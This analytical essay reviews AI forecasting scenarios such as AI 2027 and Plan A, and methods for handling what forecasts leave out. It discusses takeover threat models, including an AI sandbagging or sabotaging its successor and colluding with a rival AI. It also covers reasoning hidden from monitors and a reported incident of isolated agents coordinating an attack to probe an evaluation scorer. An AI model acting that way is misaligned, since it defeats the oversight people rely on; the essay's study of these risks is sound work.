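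The intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* takes place inside one company, so slow adoption may not seem to affect it. Alexander pictures a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. The story also includes some slow adoption before that point, when military bureaucracy delays the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's systems.

A review of *AI 2027* in *Inference Magazine* considers how AI companies would pay for their data centres. If customers automate less work, AI companies earn less. They can then buy fewer chips for research, run fewer experiments and improve their AI more slowly, which gives customers less reason to automate. This would delay the superhuman coder.

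According to the review, the scenario has the leading company earning $120 billion by the second quarter of 2027 and using at least 80% of its computing power for research and development. At the time of the review, OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion only in 2029. Its revenue has since grown quickly, to an annual rate of almost $70 billion according to unnamed sources cited by Axios in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). If that is right, the scenario's figure for 2027 no longer looks far-fetched, and slow adoption has so far held research back less than the reviewer feared. Investors also fund chip purchases based on what they expect AI to earn later, so slow adoption would have to lower those expectations before it slowed research much.

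Adoption matters again in 2028, when the story's superintelligences have to build factories. Alexander cites Willow Run as a precedent. The American government asked Ford to build this bomber plant during the Second World War, and three years later it was producing a bomber every hour. The story assumes that superintelligences could do something comparable in one year, though Alexander doubts this.

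He expects governments to remove barriers to automation because a country that automated fully might grow by 50% a year, while one that held back might grow by 25%. He writes that delaying by more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide". His own figures don't support this. If two countries started out equal and one held back for a year, its output would be about a sixth lower than its rival's. Its output would fall to 40% of its rival's only after five years of slower growth. A government facing angry voters might accept the one-year loss, so the robot economy could start later than 2028 even if a rival country automated without delay.

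### Defences that improve alongside attack

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly change. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world with such medicine should be much better protected against the biological weapons used in the scenario's "race" ending.

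His estimates of that protection allow a rough check. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if measures push this number below one. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5:

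4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Epidemiologists usually put R₀ for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut in transmission would therefore just about stop it. But Buterin's overall range is a 10- to 20-fold cut, and a tenfold cut would let measles keep spreading. These measures alone would leave little or no margin against a weapon that spread more easily than measles.

Early detection could help more, since the weapon in the story spreads unnoticed. Buterin proposes devices that continually scan the environment for unknown viral sequences and could detect a virus while it was still rare. He doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly, but he argues that an AI already in a powerful position would be deterred from attacking if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing.

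In *AI 2027*, thousands of copies of Agent-2 can find software weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Buterin expects this advantage to disappear once developers have equally good AI, because they can find the flaws before releasing their code. Windows on Theory also predicts that defenders will gain more in the long run, since even a small charity could afford AI security staff working around the clock. But attackers may adopt the new tools first, and in a fast takeoff a short advantage could be enough for them to succeed.

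If Buterin is right, people's last chance to keep control comes later than December 2027, and an attack in 2030 is less likely to happen or to succeed. He says this holds only if the leading AI does not control the local authorities that run the defences, it cannot disable all the defences by hacking, and people still want to defend themselves.

The race ending does not meet the first condition. By 2030 Consensus-1 controls almost everything, so the AI that would install the air filters is also planning the attack. Alexander adds that freely available models would not keep it in check. In the scenario they trail the leading models by a year or two, about as long as the whole intelligence explosion takes.

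So the dispute depends on whether a strong AI exists outside the leader's control. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only one month behind. Lifland thinks people could probably use other companies' AIs to watch for rogue ones. But when research moves at 50 times the ordinary pace, a one-month lag equals about four years of ordinary research. Rivals this close would make good defenders in a slow takeoff but might be far too weak in a fast one.

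Slow adoption would also hurt the defenders. The factories in the scenario are built in special zones with few rules, while air filters and sensors would have to be installed in ordinary schools and offices. An AI could therefore prepare an attack faster than people could install them, even if both sides had the same technology.

### Conflict between AIs

In the race ending, Agent-4 needs only about a month to build Agent-5 and make it loyal. Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 would take the risk, because aligning a more capable AI might be hard for it too, and a mistake would leave it at the mercy of an AI with different goals. Agent-4 might therefore delay Agent-5 by sandbagging (secretly working below its ability). It might also report dangerous faults in Agent-5 to the humans. The delay would give people longer to discover what Agent-4 was doing.

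Gatlen gives a 21.3% chance that Agent-4 would believe, after a month, that it had aligned Agent-5 well enough. If it didn't, he gives a 58.2% chance that sandbagging or sabotage would cause a delay of at least three months. Together, these figures imply a 46% chance of such a delay:

(1 − 0.213) × 0.582 ≈ 0.46

The decimals suggest more precision than the estimates have, since Gatlen bases them on intuition.

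Lifland told AXRP that, as far as he remembered, Agent-4 already does some sandbagging in the story. He also thinks its task might be easier than the one people face, because it could put perhaps 1,000 times as much high-quality thought into the problem and because passing on goals that an AI already has may be easier than instilling different ones. Close rivals would also limit how long Agent-4 could hold Agent-5 back. If another company were only one month behind, a three-month delay would give that company's AI the lead.

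Gatlen also questions the secret bargain between Agent-5 and the Chinese AI. The weaker AI couldn't easily check that Agent-5 was designing their joint successor honestly, and extracting and combining the two AIs' values might take years. He considers a lottery as an alternative. If a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, leave Agent-5 in control 40% of the time, and leave the Chinese AI in control 10% of the time, a lottery with odds of 80% to 20% would double each AI's chance of taking control. But the loser would still have to accept deletion, so this doesn't solve the problem of trust.

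If the bargain failed, people could end up better or worse off. The Chinese AI might convince governments to shut both systems down, or it might get China to bomb American data centres. Lifland thinks several misaligned AIs would probably cooperate, though that depends on how similar their goals are. Harms expects them to avoid open war and split the resources.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that present-day AIs can work together on a large scale even when their developers mean to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This partly fits the view in the Windows on Theory essay that current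 AIs misbehave in ways related to their task and don't pursue a hidden goal. The attack doesn't refute the essay's conclusion that one AI can monitor another without colluding with it, because none of the agents had the job of monitoring the others.

AIs' fear of their successors might protect people. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, describes an argument by an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, about a world where many AIs trade with one another. Each AI would expect better ones to make it obsolete one day, so it would have a reason to respect the property of obsolete owners, including humans. Lifland objects that intelligence has limits, and an AI that had reached them would no longer fear replacement. The protection could last a long time in a slow takeoff but only briefly in a fast one.

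### Gradual loss of influence without a takeover

People could lose their influence even if no AI seized power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to keep them running. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI can do this work more cheaply, every company and ministry has a reason to replace its staff, and those that refuse fall behind. Governments then raise less of their revenue from taxes on wages, so they have less to lose by ignoring the public. The owners of AI systems also have more money to spend on influencing the law.

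The problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe would matter most for the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the main remaining danger is the small committee that controls Safer-4. In their account, even if the committee gave up its power and thousands of organisations each had a loyal AI, competition would still push all of them to replace people. A good future would then be less certain, even with an aligned superintelligence, than this ending suggests.

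*AI 2027* includes part of this process. By 2030 in the race ending, humans still formally approve some decisions, but the AIs are so much better at making them that this approval means little. A country that refused to put AIs in charge would lose to one that did. This dependence ends in extinction in the scenario, but Lifland gives less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, because keeping them alive would take very little of its resources. Human survival without any real influence therefore deserves more attention than it gets in the scenario's two endings, which focus on extinction and rescue.

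Windows on Theory guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will probably be a combination of many failures rather than a single event. It is more hopeful about economic inequality, arguing that as long as democracy survives, a government would have to respond if AI caused most voters serious economic pain. *AI 2040*, in which most Americans live on state payments, makes a similar assumption about those payments. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that votes would still influence governments that no longer needed voters' labour or taxes. Windows on Theory also notes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

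Lifland considers slower takeoffs plausible, but finds them harder to analyse and less pressing, because people could deal with them later. This is reasonable if the danger grows slowly and leaves people able to respond. Gradual disempowerment, however, would weaken the workers, voters and officials who would have to respond, so they could do less the longer they waited.

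## How forecasters mark what they have not modelled

Critics found most of these omissions by comparing the scenarios with what they knew about politics, disease or AI. Forecasters can also mark the gaps themselves. A mark is useful if it shows which conclusions the omitted effect would change and in which direction, but most current methods do only part of this.

### Warnings attached to the story

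The simplest method is to warn the reader, as *AI 2027* does in a note attached to late 2026 that describes the forecast up to that point as "substantially more grounded than what follows". This is partly because the earlier years were closer at the time of writing, and partly because straight trend lines stop working once AI speeds up AI research.

The note also gives the uncertainty a size. If events can run up to five times faster or slower, the 12 months of 2027 in the story could take anything from about ten weeks to five years.

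The notes to AI 2027 mark the start of 2027 as the point where the forecast becomes less certain, but they don't identify which later claims are the most doubtful. In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its new AI in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. These figures are as exact as those for 2025, although the authors have much less support for them. Someone who reads the story without opening the notes would not see that the forecast becomes less certain in 2027.

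Some warnings in *AI 2027* are narrower. In a footnote on OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense, the authors say they aren't at all confident that the financing would take this form, and that they picked one to be concrete. Little else in the story depends on that choice.

Another note concerns the progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 100 can't last long. If ordinary research would reach diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, research at 100 times the speed would reach them in 18 to 37 days. This note is more useful than the general warning because the reader learns what would end the rapid progress and roughly when.

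### Conditions on a forecast

Forecasters can also leave an effect out openly by stating a condition. In its 2026 updates, AI Futures Project assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates don't allow for a law that limits training or a company that holds back for safety. Someone who expects governments to intervene can accept the forecast and still expect AGI later. But readers who want to know when AGI will actually arrive also have to estimate how likely a slowdown is.

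The condition also makes the forecast hard to score. If an Automated Coder arrived two years late, the forecasters could blame a slowdown, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 would already give them some grounds. They could prevent this by saying in advance how long a pause must last before the condition fails. The phrase "technically feasible" is open to interpretation too. If a company buys fewer chips because investors lose interest, the obstacle isn't technical, but few people would call it a deliberate slowdown either.

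Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to include more conditions, showing how predicted dates would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. An official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't know whether a policy would change that chance.

Their own review for RAND largely assumes that investment and technical progress will continue. They consider another "AI winter", a long slump in research, plausible, and list possible causes such as tighter credit and public backlash. They don't develop that scenario in detail, so the reader knows about the omission but can't tell what difference it would make.

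### Branching endings

A second ending can show which decision a forecast depends on. In *AI 2027* that decision is the committee's vote on Agent-4. But comparing the endings does not expose errors in the assumptions they share, such as one company being well ahead.

Readers may also assume that two endings are equally likely. The authors wrote the race ending first, and say they weren't trying to reach any particular conclusion. They then added the slowdown ending specifically to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, treats the slowdown ending as showing that things could in theory turn out well, not as a strategy.

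Scenarios with different endings can still share errors. Several of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios have the same opening until some event separates them, so a mistake in that opening would affect all of them. Each scenario has a section on its assumptions, where readers can look for such mistakes.

### Aims and predictions in AI 2040

*AI 2040* combines a recommended deal with predictions of its effects, so readers need to know which is which. The timeline is neither a recommendation nor a prediction. AI Futures Project explains in *Plan A* that it doesn't know how much time remains, but needed definite dates to write a definite story.

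The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had helped criticise and improve Plan A before publication, didn't think this was clear enough. In a response called "Selective Optimism", he described the plan as an optimistic forecast. In Mowshowitz's summary, Ngo objects that readers can't easily tell which parts they should aim for and which are there for realism. Many other readers reported the same trouble.

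Kyle Corbitt couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country in 2030. If the data centres are part of the recommendation, he is objecting that politicians couldn't carry it out, and AI Futures Project could look for another location. If they are a prediction about what would follow from the deal, he is objecting that the forecast is wrong. Readers need to know which it is to judge how much his objection weakens the plan.

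Thomas Larsen, the lead author, replied to Ngo by pointing to a supplement that shows which parts of Plan A are aspirational and which are realistic. The project's website also lists a supplement called *Plan A Assumptions*. Larsen's reply answers Ngo only for people who open the supplement, and few will. Mowshowitz expects that most people who discuss Plan A won't read even the main text and will reduce it to a few sentences about slowing down and making a deal with China.

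Mowshowitz thinks the problem has no good solution, because anyone who tells a story has to choose one path and balance realism against hope. He thinks it would be far worse to stop telling such stories. But the authors could keep the story and label each major event in the text as an aim, a prediction or a convenience.

Some parts would be hard to label even then. Ngo disliked the emphasis on a race with China and expected other disruptions. Larsen answered that people think and talk in terms of a race, especially in Washington, so the emphasis is partly a concession to the audience. The handoff to AIs would also be hard to label. According to Mowshowitz, the authors would prefer a slower handoff than the one they describe, so readers shouldn't take its speed as advice.

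Ngo also suggested removing the dates, because readers would focus on 2040 and miss the details. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then complain about the missing dates. Removing them would also make the predictions much harder to check.

On its website, AI Futures Project puts both its alignment roadmap and its plan for space under the heading "Speculative Analysis". The main story's happy ending depends on alignment succeeding, so the label matters for that story too, but most of its readers would never see it.

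### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project has its own test for policies, called scenario scrutiny. The writer imagines that a policy has been adopted, then asks at each step how companies, voters and rival governments would respond and whether the policy would still work. If the next step needs an unlikely stroke of luck, the writer has found a weakness in the policy.

Writing the plan to control AI chips as a story raises questions that a short policy brief could skip. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI Futures Project estimates the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The story's writer has to decide who holds the other 1.5%, what they could build with them, and whether inspectors would notice. AI Futures Project addresses these questions in a separate supplement on covert projects.

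AI Futures Project thinks few people in AI policy use the method because they have little to gain from it. Testing their own proposal may expose its problems, and testing a rival's takes a lot of work for a small advantage in the debate. AI Futures Project also asks critics to compare Plan A with the best existing alternatives, not with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices.

But a policy's supporters are usually the ones who write the story in which it succeeds. The AI policy researcher Séb Krier argues that anyone can easily design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. He shares Ngo's worry that such stories blur description, prediction and advice, and adds that their detail can make them seem more coherent than they are. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, AI Futures Project concedes that events will never follow Plan A exactly and defends the value of planning.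 The value of planning is a good reason to write the story, but it doesn't show that another team would have found the same weaknesses.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects it to fail at a different step. He thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead anyway. At most, he hopes the attempt would produce enough evidence to convince world leaders to shut down AI development. The team spent a year on the project without writing that failure into its main story, so scenario scrutiny works best when people who disagree about the hard parts each write their own version.

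### Combining factors systematically

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used morphological analysis, which starts with factors that could shape the future rather than with a story. The user lists the factors and considers every combination of them. CFG began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. One is whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agree to binding limits on AI.

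CFG treated each factor as either true or false, which gives

2^9 = 512

combinations. The team then looked at pairs and triplets of factors and discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. CFG explains four such exclusions, which together would leave 210 of the 512 combinations.

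The team used its judgement to group the remaining combinations into about ten stories, then revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. For instance, it had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some experts thought a long standoff was also plausible, so the published arms race scenario has both endings.

This method can turn up futures that nobody would have thought to write about. CFG also published the factors it dropped, with its reasons, so readers can look up a missing effect. One is public backlash, which CFG defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to stop AI progress completely. CFG dropped it because it would act through other factors, for example by making an international agreement more likely. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how well AI can work by itself.

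Each reason makes sense separately, but together they leave out a feedback loop. AI that works by itself could cause job losses, which could cause a backlash, which could lead to an agreement that limits AI. CFG's analysis includes the AI and the agreement, but not the job losses and backlash that could connect them. A planner could therefore treat the two as independent when one might cause the other.

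Treating factors as true or false also hides differences of degree. CFG counts a developer as a clear front-runner if it is a year ahead, so a lead of 11 months counts the same as no lead.

CFG's team also left out some futures it considered plausible, in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought policymakers had more to learn from cases of misuse. CFG gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and a reader who estimated the risk of misuse by counting the endings that include it would therefore probably get too high a figure.

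### Assumptions and signposts

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, and Dewar described it in a 2002 book of the same name. Planners start with an existing plan, list its assumptions, and look for any that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force major changes to the plan. It is vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail during the period the plan covers.

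For each such assumption, the planners choose signposts that would show it was failing. They also look for shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Sarma and colleagues suggest adding this method to the ones AI forecasters already use.

*AI 2027* assumes that the American company has a lead of a few months. This assumption is load-bearing, since a company with a rival one month behind might not dare to replace Agent-4. It is also vulnerable, and the gap in months between the leading companies would be an obvious signpost. The team saw this gap narrowing before publication. If it had written a list of load-bearing assumptions, it could at least have told readers that this one was already in doubt.

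The method can't help with an assumption that nobody notices, and people who share an assumption are the least likely to notice it. Signposts can also fail because nobody acts on them. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, but warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, and no single such milestone changed policy dramatically.

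They suspect this is partly because people can't define the right threshold in advance and disagree about what it means once AI has crossed it. Signposts are therefore more useful to forecasters for deciding when to rethink an assumption than to governments for deciding what to do.

### Calibrated confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tells its authors to express uncertainty in standard terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. They rate confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The IPCC doesn't estimate how likely each path of future emissions is, so many of its projections are forecasts conditional on a particular path, with a confidence level attached.

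AI forecasters could label individual claims in the same way. In *AI 2027*, the growth of computing power up to 2026 would deserve much higher confidence than the 2030 date of the biological attack. Readers would then see how confident the forecasters are in each claim, as well as a general warning about everything after 2026.

Sarma and colleagues already do something similar for the evidence behind forecasts. They rate the robustness of trends in computing power and investment as high, of the continued success of larger models as medium, and of specific dates for AGI as low. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate any forecast will be.

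Readers often misunderstand such terms. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers of IPCC statements tended to interpret "very likely" as a much lower probability than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

Agreement between experts adds to the evidence only if they reached their views independently. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake. Forecasters also can't attach a confidence level to an effect that nobody has thought of, because they can only label claims they have made.

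### Gaps in AI forecasting

The IPCC can also compare climate models from many competing teams, which have improved them over decades. AI forecasters have far less to draw on. In their review, published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues identify five gaps:

| Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Small teams build influential models without systematic outside review | Independent replication, competing models, and critics who look for cases where a forecast fails |
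| Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived | Forecasting contests on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away |
| Tests of AI ability wear out faster than researchers can replace them | Permanent funding for independent testers, with new or secret questions |
| No validated model connects AI's abilities to changes in society | Data on adoption and productivity, and models that include regulation and organisational obstacles |
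| No real-time indicators would warn of rapid gains in ability | Standard measures of how much AI contributes to AI research |

Outside review is the most direct way to find omissions. The critic titotal prompted AI Futures Project to find the bug that had shifted its median by nine months. Contests would show who forecasts well, and could show that even experts do poorly. When the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress on some tests, including one in mathematics. But Sarma and colleagues warn that success with short-term questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

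They also discuss how forecasts can change what they predict, which isn't one of the five gaps. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target for the whole chip industry. Companies planned around it because they expected their rivals to. A widely read forecast of AGI in 2027 could likewise attract investment and bring AGI closer, or alarm governments and delay it. The five gaps concern how AI reaches AGI and spreads through the economy, so filling them all would still leave forecasters with little to say about a world run by superintelligence.

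Sarma and colleagues disclose that they used language models to draft most of their text, then checked and revised it themselves. They corrected invented citations and overstated claims, and watched for blind spots that the models might share. Omissions are harder to correct than errors, though, because a missing topic leaves a checker with nothing to look up.

### An illustrative register entry

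Project managers often record risks in a register, where they answer the same questions about each one. Forecasters could do the same for effects they leave out. This approach would suit the claim in *AI 2027* that by spring 2027, OpenBrain's AIs think in a form that people can't read.

Language models usually reason by writing text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries

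log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

of information. The model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Feeding this state straight back into the model could carry more than 1,000 times as much information, but people would probably find it very hard to interpret. *AI 2027* calls this way of thinking "neuralese". As far as the authors knew in April 2025, no leading company used it in its best models, because it made training less efficient. They expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027.

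In an appendix, they accept that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and they write that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A register entry could spell out what that means. The one below is an illustration and doesn't come from *AI 2027*:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
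| Claim | By spring 2027, OpenBrain's AIs think in a form that people can't read |
| Omitted effect | AIs keep reasoning in mostly faithful English, so people notice deception earlier |
| Direction | Loss of control becomes less likely; later milestones may also slip, because the AIs think less efficiently |
| Possible size | Anything from no change, if the committee ignores clear evidence, to a different ending, since two changed votes would reverse its 6–4 decision |
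| Signpost | How a leading company's AI reasons when it first does all of the company's coding |
| Dependent conclusion | Humans probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027 |

The signpost refers to a stage of development rather than a date because AI Futures Project has changed its dates since publication. If AIs still reasoned in English in April 2027, that might only mean the whole schedule was late. Outsiders would also need access to a company's internal models to check the signpost, since in the scenario OpenBrain keeps its best AI secret for months.

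The entry gives readers a reason to doubt the race ending more than the other predictions for after 2026. For example, readable reasoning would barely change the estimate of how fast factories can build robots, though the factories might start later.

The direction is the least certain part of the entry. *AI 2027* also considers a future in which companies train AIs to make their English reasoning look good, and the AIs learn to pass each other hidden messages in harmless-looking text. Researchers could test for this by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the AI's answer changes. If it doesn't, the text may not show how the AI reached its answer. Loss of control could then become more likely, because people who trusted the text would be easier to deceive than people who knew they couldn't read the AI's thoughts.

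## How omitted effects should change a scenario's probabilities

A forecaster who has recorded an omitted effect's direction and possible size still has to decide how far to change the probabilities. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a rule for this, developed in a study of whether particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. The paper notes that physicists who put the chance of disaster at one in a billion have estimated it on the assumption that their argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of that is usually much higher than one in a billion.

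### The adequacy formula

Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the features that matter for a question as precisely as the question requires. An adequate model can be simplified or even false. Newton's mechanics, for example, is adequate for many purposes but not for calculating how electrons orbit in an atom. If X is the event of interest, then

P(X) = P(X | model adequate) × P(model adequate) + P(X | model inadequate) × P(model inadequate)

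The vertical bar means "given that". P(X | model adequate) is the model's output. P(X | model inadequate), called the outside estimate, is the forecaster's estimate of the probability of X if the model has left out or misjudged something important.

Suppose a takeoff model gives a 40% chance of catastrophe. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is adequate, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if it isn't:

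0.40 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

The answer is 30%, ten points below the model output. The outside estimate is the hardest of these numbers to defend, so it is worth varying. An outside estimate of 5% gives a result of 26%, and one of 50% gives 44%. Doubt about the model can therefore raise the probability of catastrophe as well as lower it.

The outside estimate has to be the probability of catastrophe if this particular model is badly wrong. It should rest on something that doesn't share the model's assumptions, such as the history of other technologies or a separate argument about AI. A forecaster who reuses a hunch from before the model existed may be estimating something else.

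The 60% also needs some support. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For a takeoff model, the theory would include the idea that better AI speeds up AI research. If a forecaster gives the theory an 80% chance of being adequate, the model an 80% chance if the theory is, and the calculations a 95% chance of being correct, the product is about 61%.

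*Probing the Improbable* includes two historical examples of omitted effects. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. His calculation left out radioactive heating, which nobody had discovered yet. In 1954, American weapons designers left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model of the Castle Bravo bomb, although they understood the theory involved. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million. A careful critic could have found the lithium-7 omission but not Kelvin's. Outside review of a takeoff model should therefore increase confidence in the model and its calculations much more than in the theory behind them.

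Whether a model is adequate also depends on the question. The growth equation without a ceiling gave the right date for a hundredfold improvement but useless answers for any later date. Someone might reasonably give the models behind *AI 2027* a 70% chance of being adequate for predicting when automated coding arrives, but only a 10% chance for predicting who governs in 2035. A single figure for trust in the scenario would be wrong for both questions.

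The result depends just as much on how broadly the forecaster defines X. If X is the exact plot of the race ending, with its dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, the outside estimate is close to zero, because a world that departs from the model is very unlikely to reproduce every detail. If the model gives X a 5% probability and has a 60% chance of being adequate, the forecast would then fall to about 3%. If X is any loss of human control, it could happen in ways that nobody modelled, so omissions may push the estimate up.

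### When to shift and when to widen

The formula can be rearranged to show how far doubt moves an estimate:

change = P(model inadequate) × (outside estimate − model output)

In the example, the change is 0.4 × (0.15 − 0.40), or minus ten percentage points. If the outside estimate equals the model output, the change is zero, even if the model is almost certainly wrong. An omission therefore justifies a shift only if the forecaster has reason to think the event is more or less likely than the model implies where the omission matters. For example, a forecaster who knows that a model leaves out politics also needs a view on whether politics would make the event more or less likely.

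Very low and very high estimates are an exception, because almost any outside estimate will be higher than a very low one and lower than a very high one. If the report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has a one in 1,000 chance of relying on a flawed argument, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in 1,000, the combined probability is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the original figure. Ord and colleagues note that the same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. An AI forecaster whose model gives a 99% chance of catastrophe would end up at 79% with an adequacy of 60% and an outside estimate of 50%.

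Ord and colleagues developed the rule for tiny probabilities and consider it much less useful elsewhere, because an extra 0.001% makes no real difference to an estimate of 10%. But this reasoning assumes a small chance of error. The chance of a serious flaw in a takeoff model is almost certainly well above one in 1,000, so the correction can be large even for a moderate estimate.

With dates, it is easier to see what widening means. Suppose a model gives equal chances of AGI in 2030, 2032 and 2034. The forecaster then realises that it omits something which is sure to matter but could either delay AGI or bring it forward by two years, with equal probability. Compare this with an omission that has a 50% chance of causing a two-year delay and otherwise does nothing:

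| Year of AGI | Model output | Effect in either direction | Possible delay only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2030 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2032 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2034 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2036 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The effect that could move the date either way leaves the average at 2032 but spreads the dates out. The possible delay also spreads them out, and moves the average to 2033. A government that cares only about the average could ignore the two-way effect, but one that needs three years to prepare could not, because a year that had no probability in the model now has a one in six chance.

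A reader can easily repeat a correction that the forecaster has already made. If a forecaster has lengthened a published estimate to allow for unknown mistakes, and the reader adds a few more years for the same reason, the estimate will move too far. This is a good reason to publish model outputs and all-things-considered forecasts side by side.

### Lists that point in one direction

Critics of a scenario usually look for omitted effects that would make it less likely. Suppose a model puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, and a critic finds five omitted safeguards, judging that each would remove a fifth of the remaining chance of catastrophe. The estimate falls to 13%. If another critic instead finds five omitted dangers, each of which removes a fifth of the remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe, the estimate rises to 80%. Both critics could be right about every effect they list and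 still be wrong about the probability, because each looked for effects in only one direction.

In a worked example, *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describes four ways humanity might survive: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, AI's goals are compatible with human survival, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.01%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 66%.

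"AI Survival Stories" accepts that its list of four survival stories may be incomplete, though it doubts that adding others would vindicate the strong optimists. Each added story can only lower the estimated chance that AI destroys humanity, because destruction requires every story to fail. If each of the four has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 6.25%, and a fifth story of the same strength would halve it. A list of steps that must all happen before AI can destroy humanity has the same bias, since each added step makes destruction look less likely. Adding to a list of separate routes to destruction makes it look more likely.

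The probabilities in these calculations must also take account of what has already gone wrong. An AI that has deceived the people who tested its goals might well deceive the people monitoring it too. If that raises the chance that monitoring fails from 50% to 80%, the overall chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 10%. The arithmetic can also go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues put the lower end of the range for destruction at roughly 24% for someone who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance, but four 75% chances of failure multiply to about 32%.

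Most of the effects that critics say *AI 2027* omits, including public backlash, slow adoption and better defences, would delay AI or make takeover less likely. These effects partly overlap, and some work against each other. If companies adopt AI slowly, fewer people lose their jobs and the backlash is weaker, so a forecaster can't count the full effect of both. The omitted effects may still favour delay overall. Max Harms argued that surprises can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. The number of such surprises critics have found adds very little to his argument.

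A forecaster can guard against a one-sided list of omitted effects by searching equally hard for effects in the other direction before changing any number. Lifland did something like this for takeoff and leaned toward a faster one.

### Corrections in the AI Futures forecasts

AI Futures Project has published model outputs next to all-things-considered forecasts since December 2025, so readers can see how its members correct for omissions. In the table, AC stands for Automated Coder.

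| Forecaster | Quantity | Model output | All-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median date of AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Date by which AC is 90% likely | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AC to ASI in under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AC to ASI in under three years | 43% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median date of AC | Late 2029 | Unchanged, with wider tails |
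| Halstead, August 2026 | AC by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | AC by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

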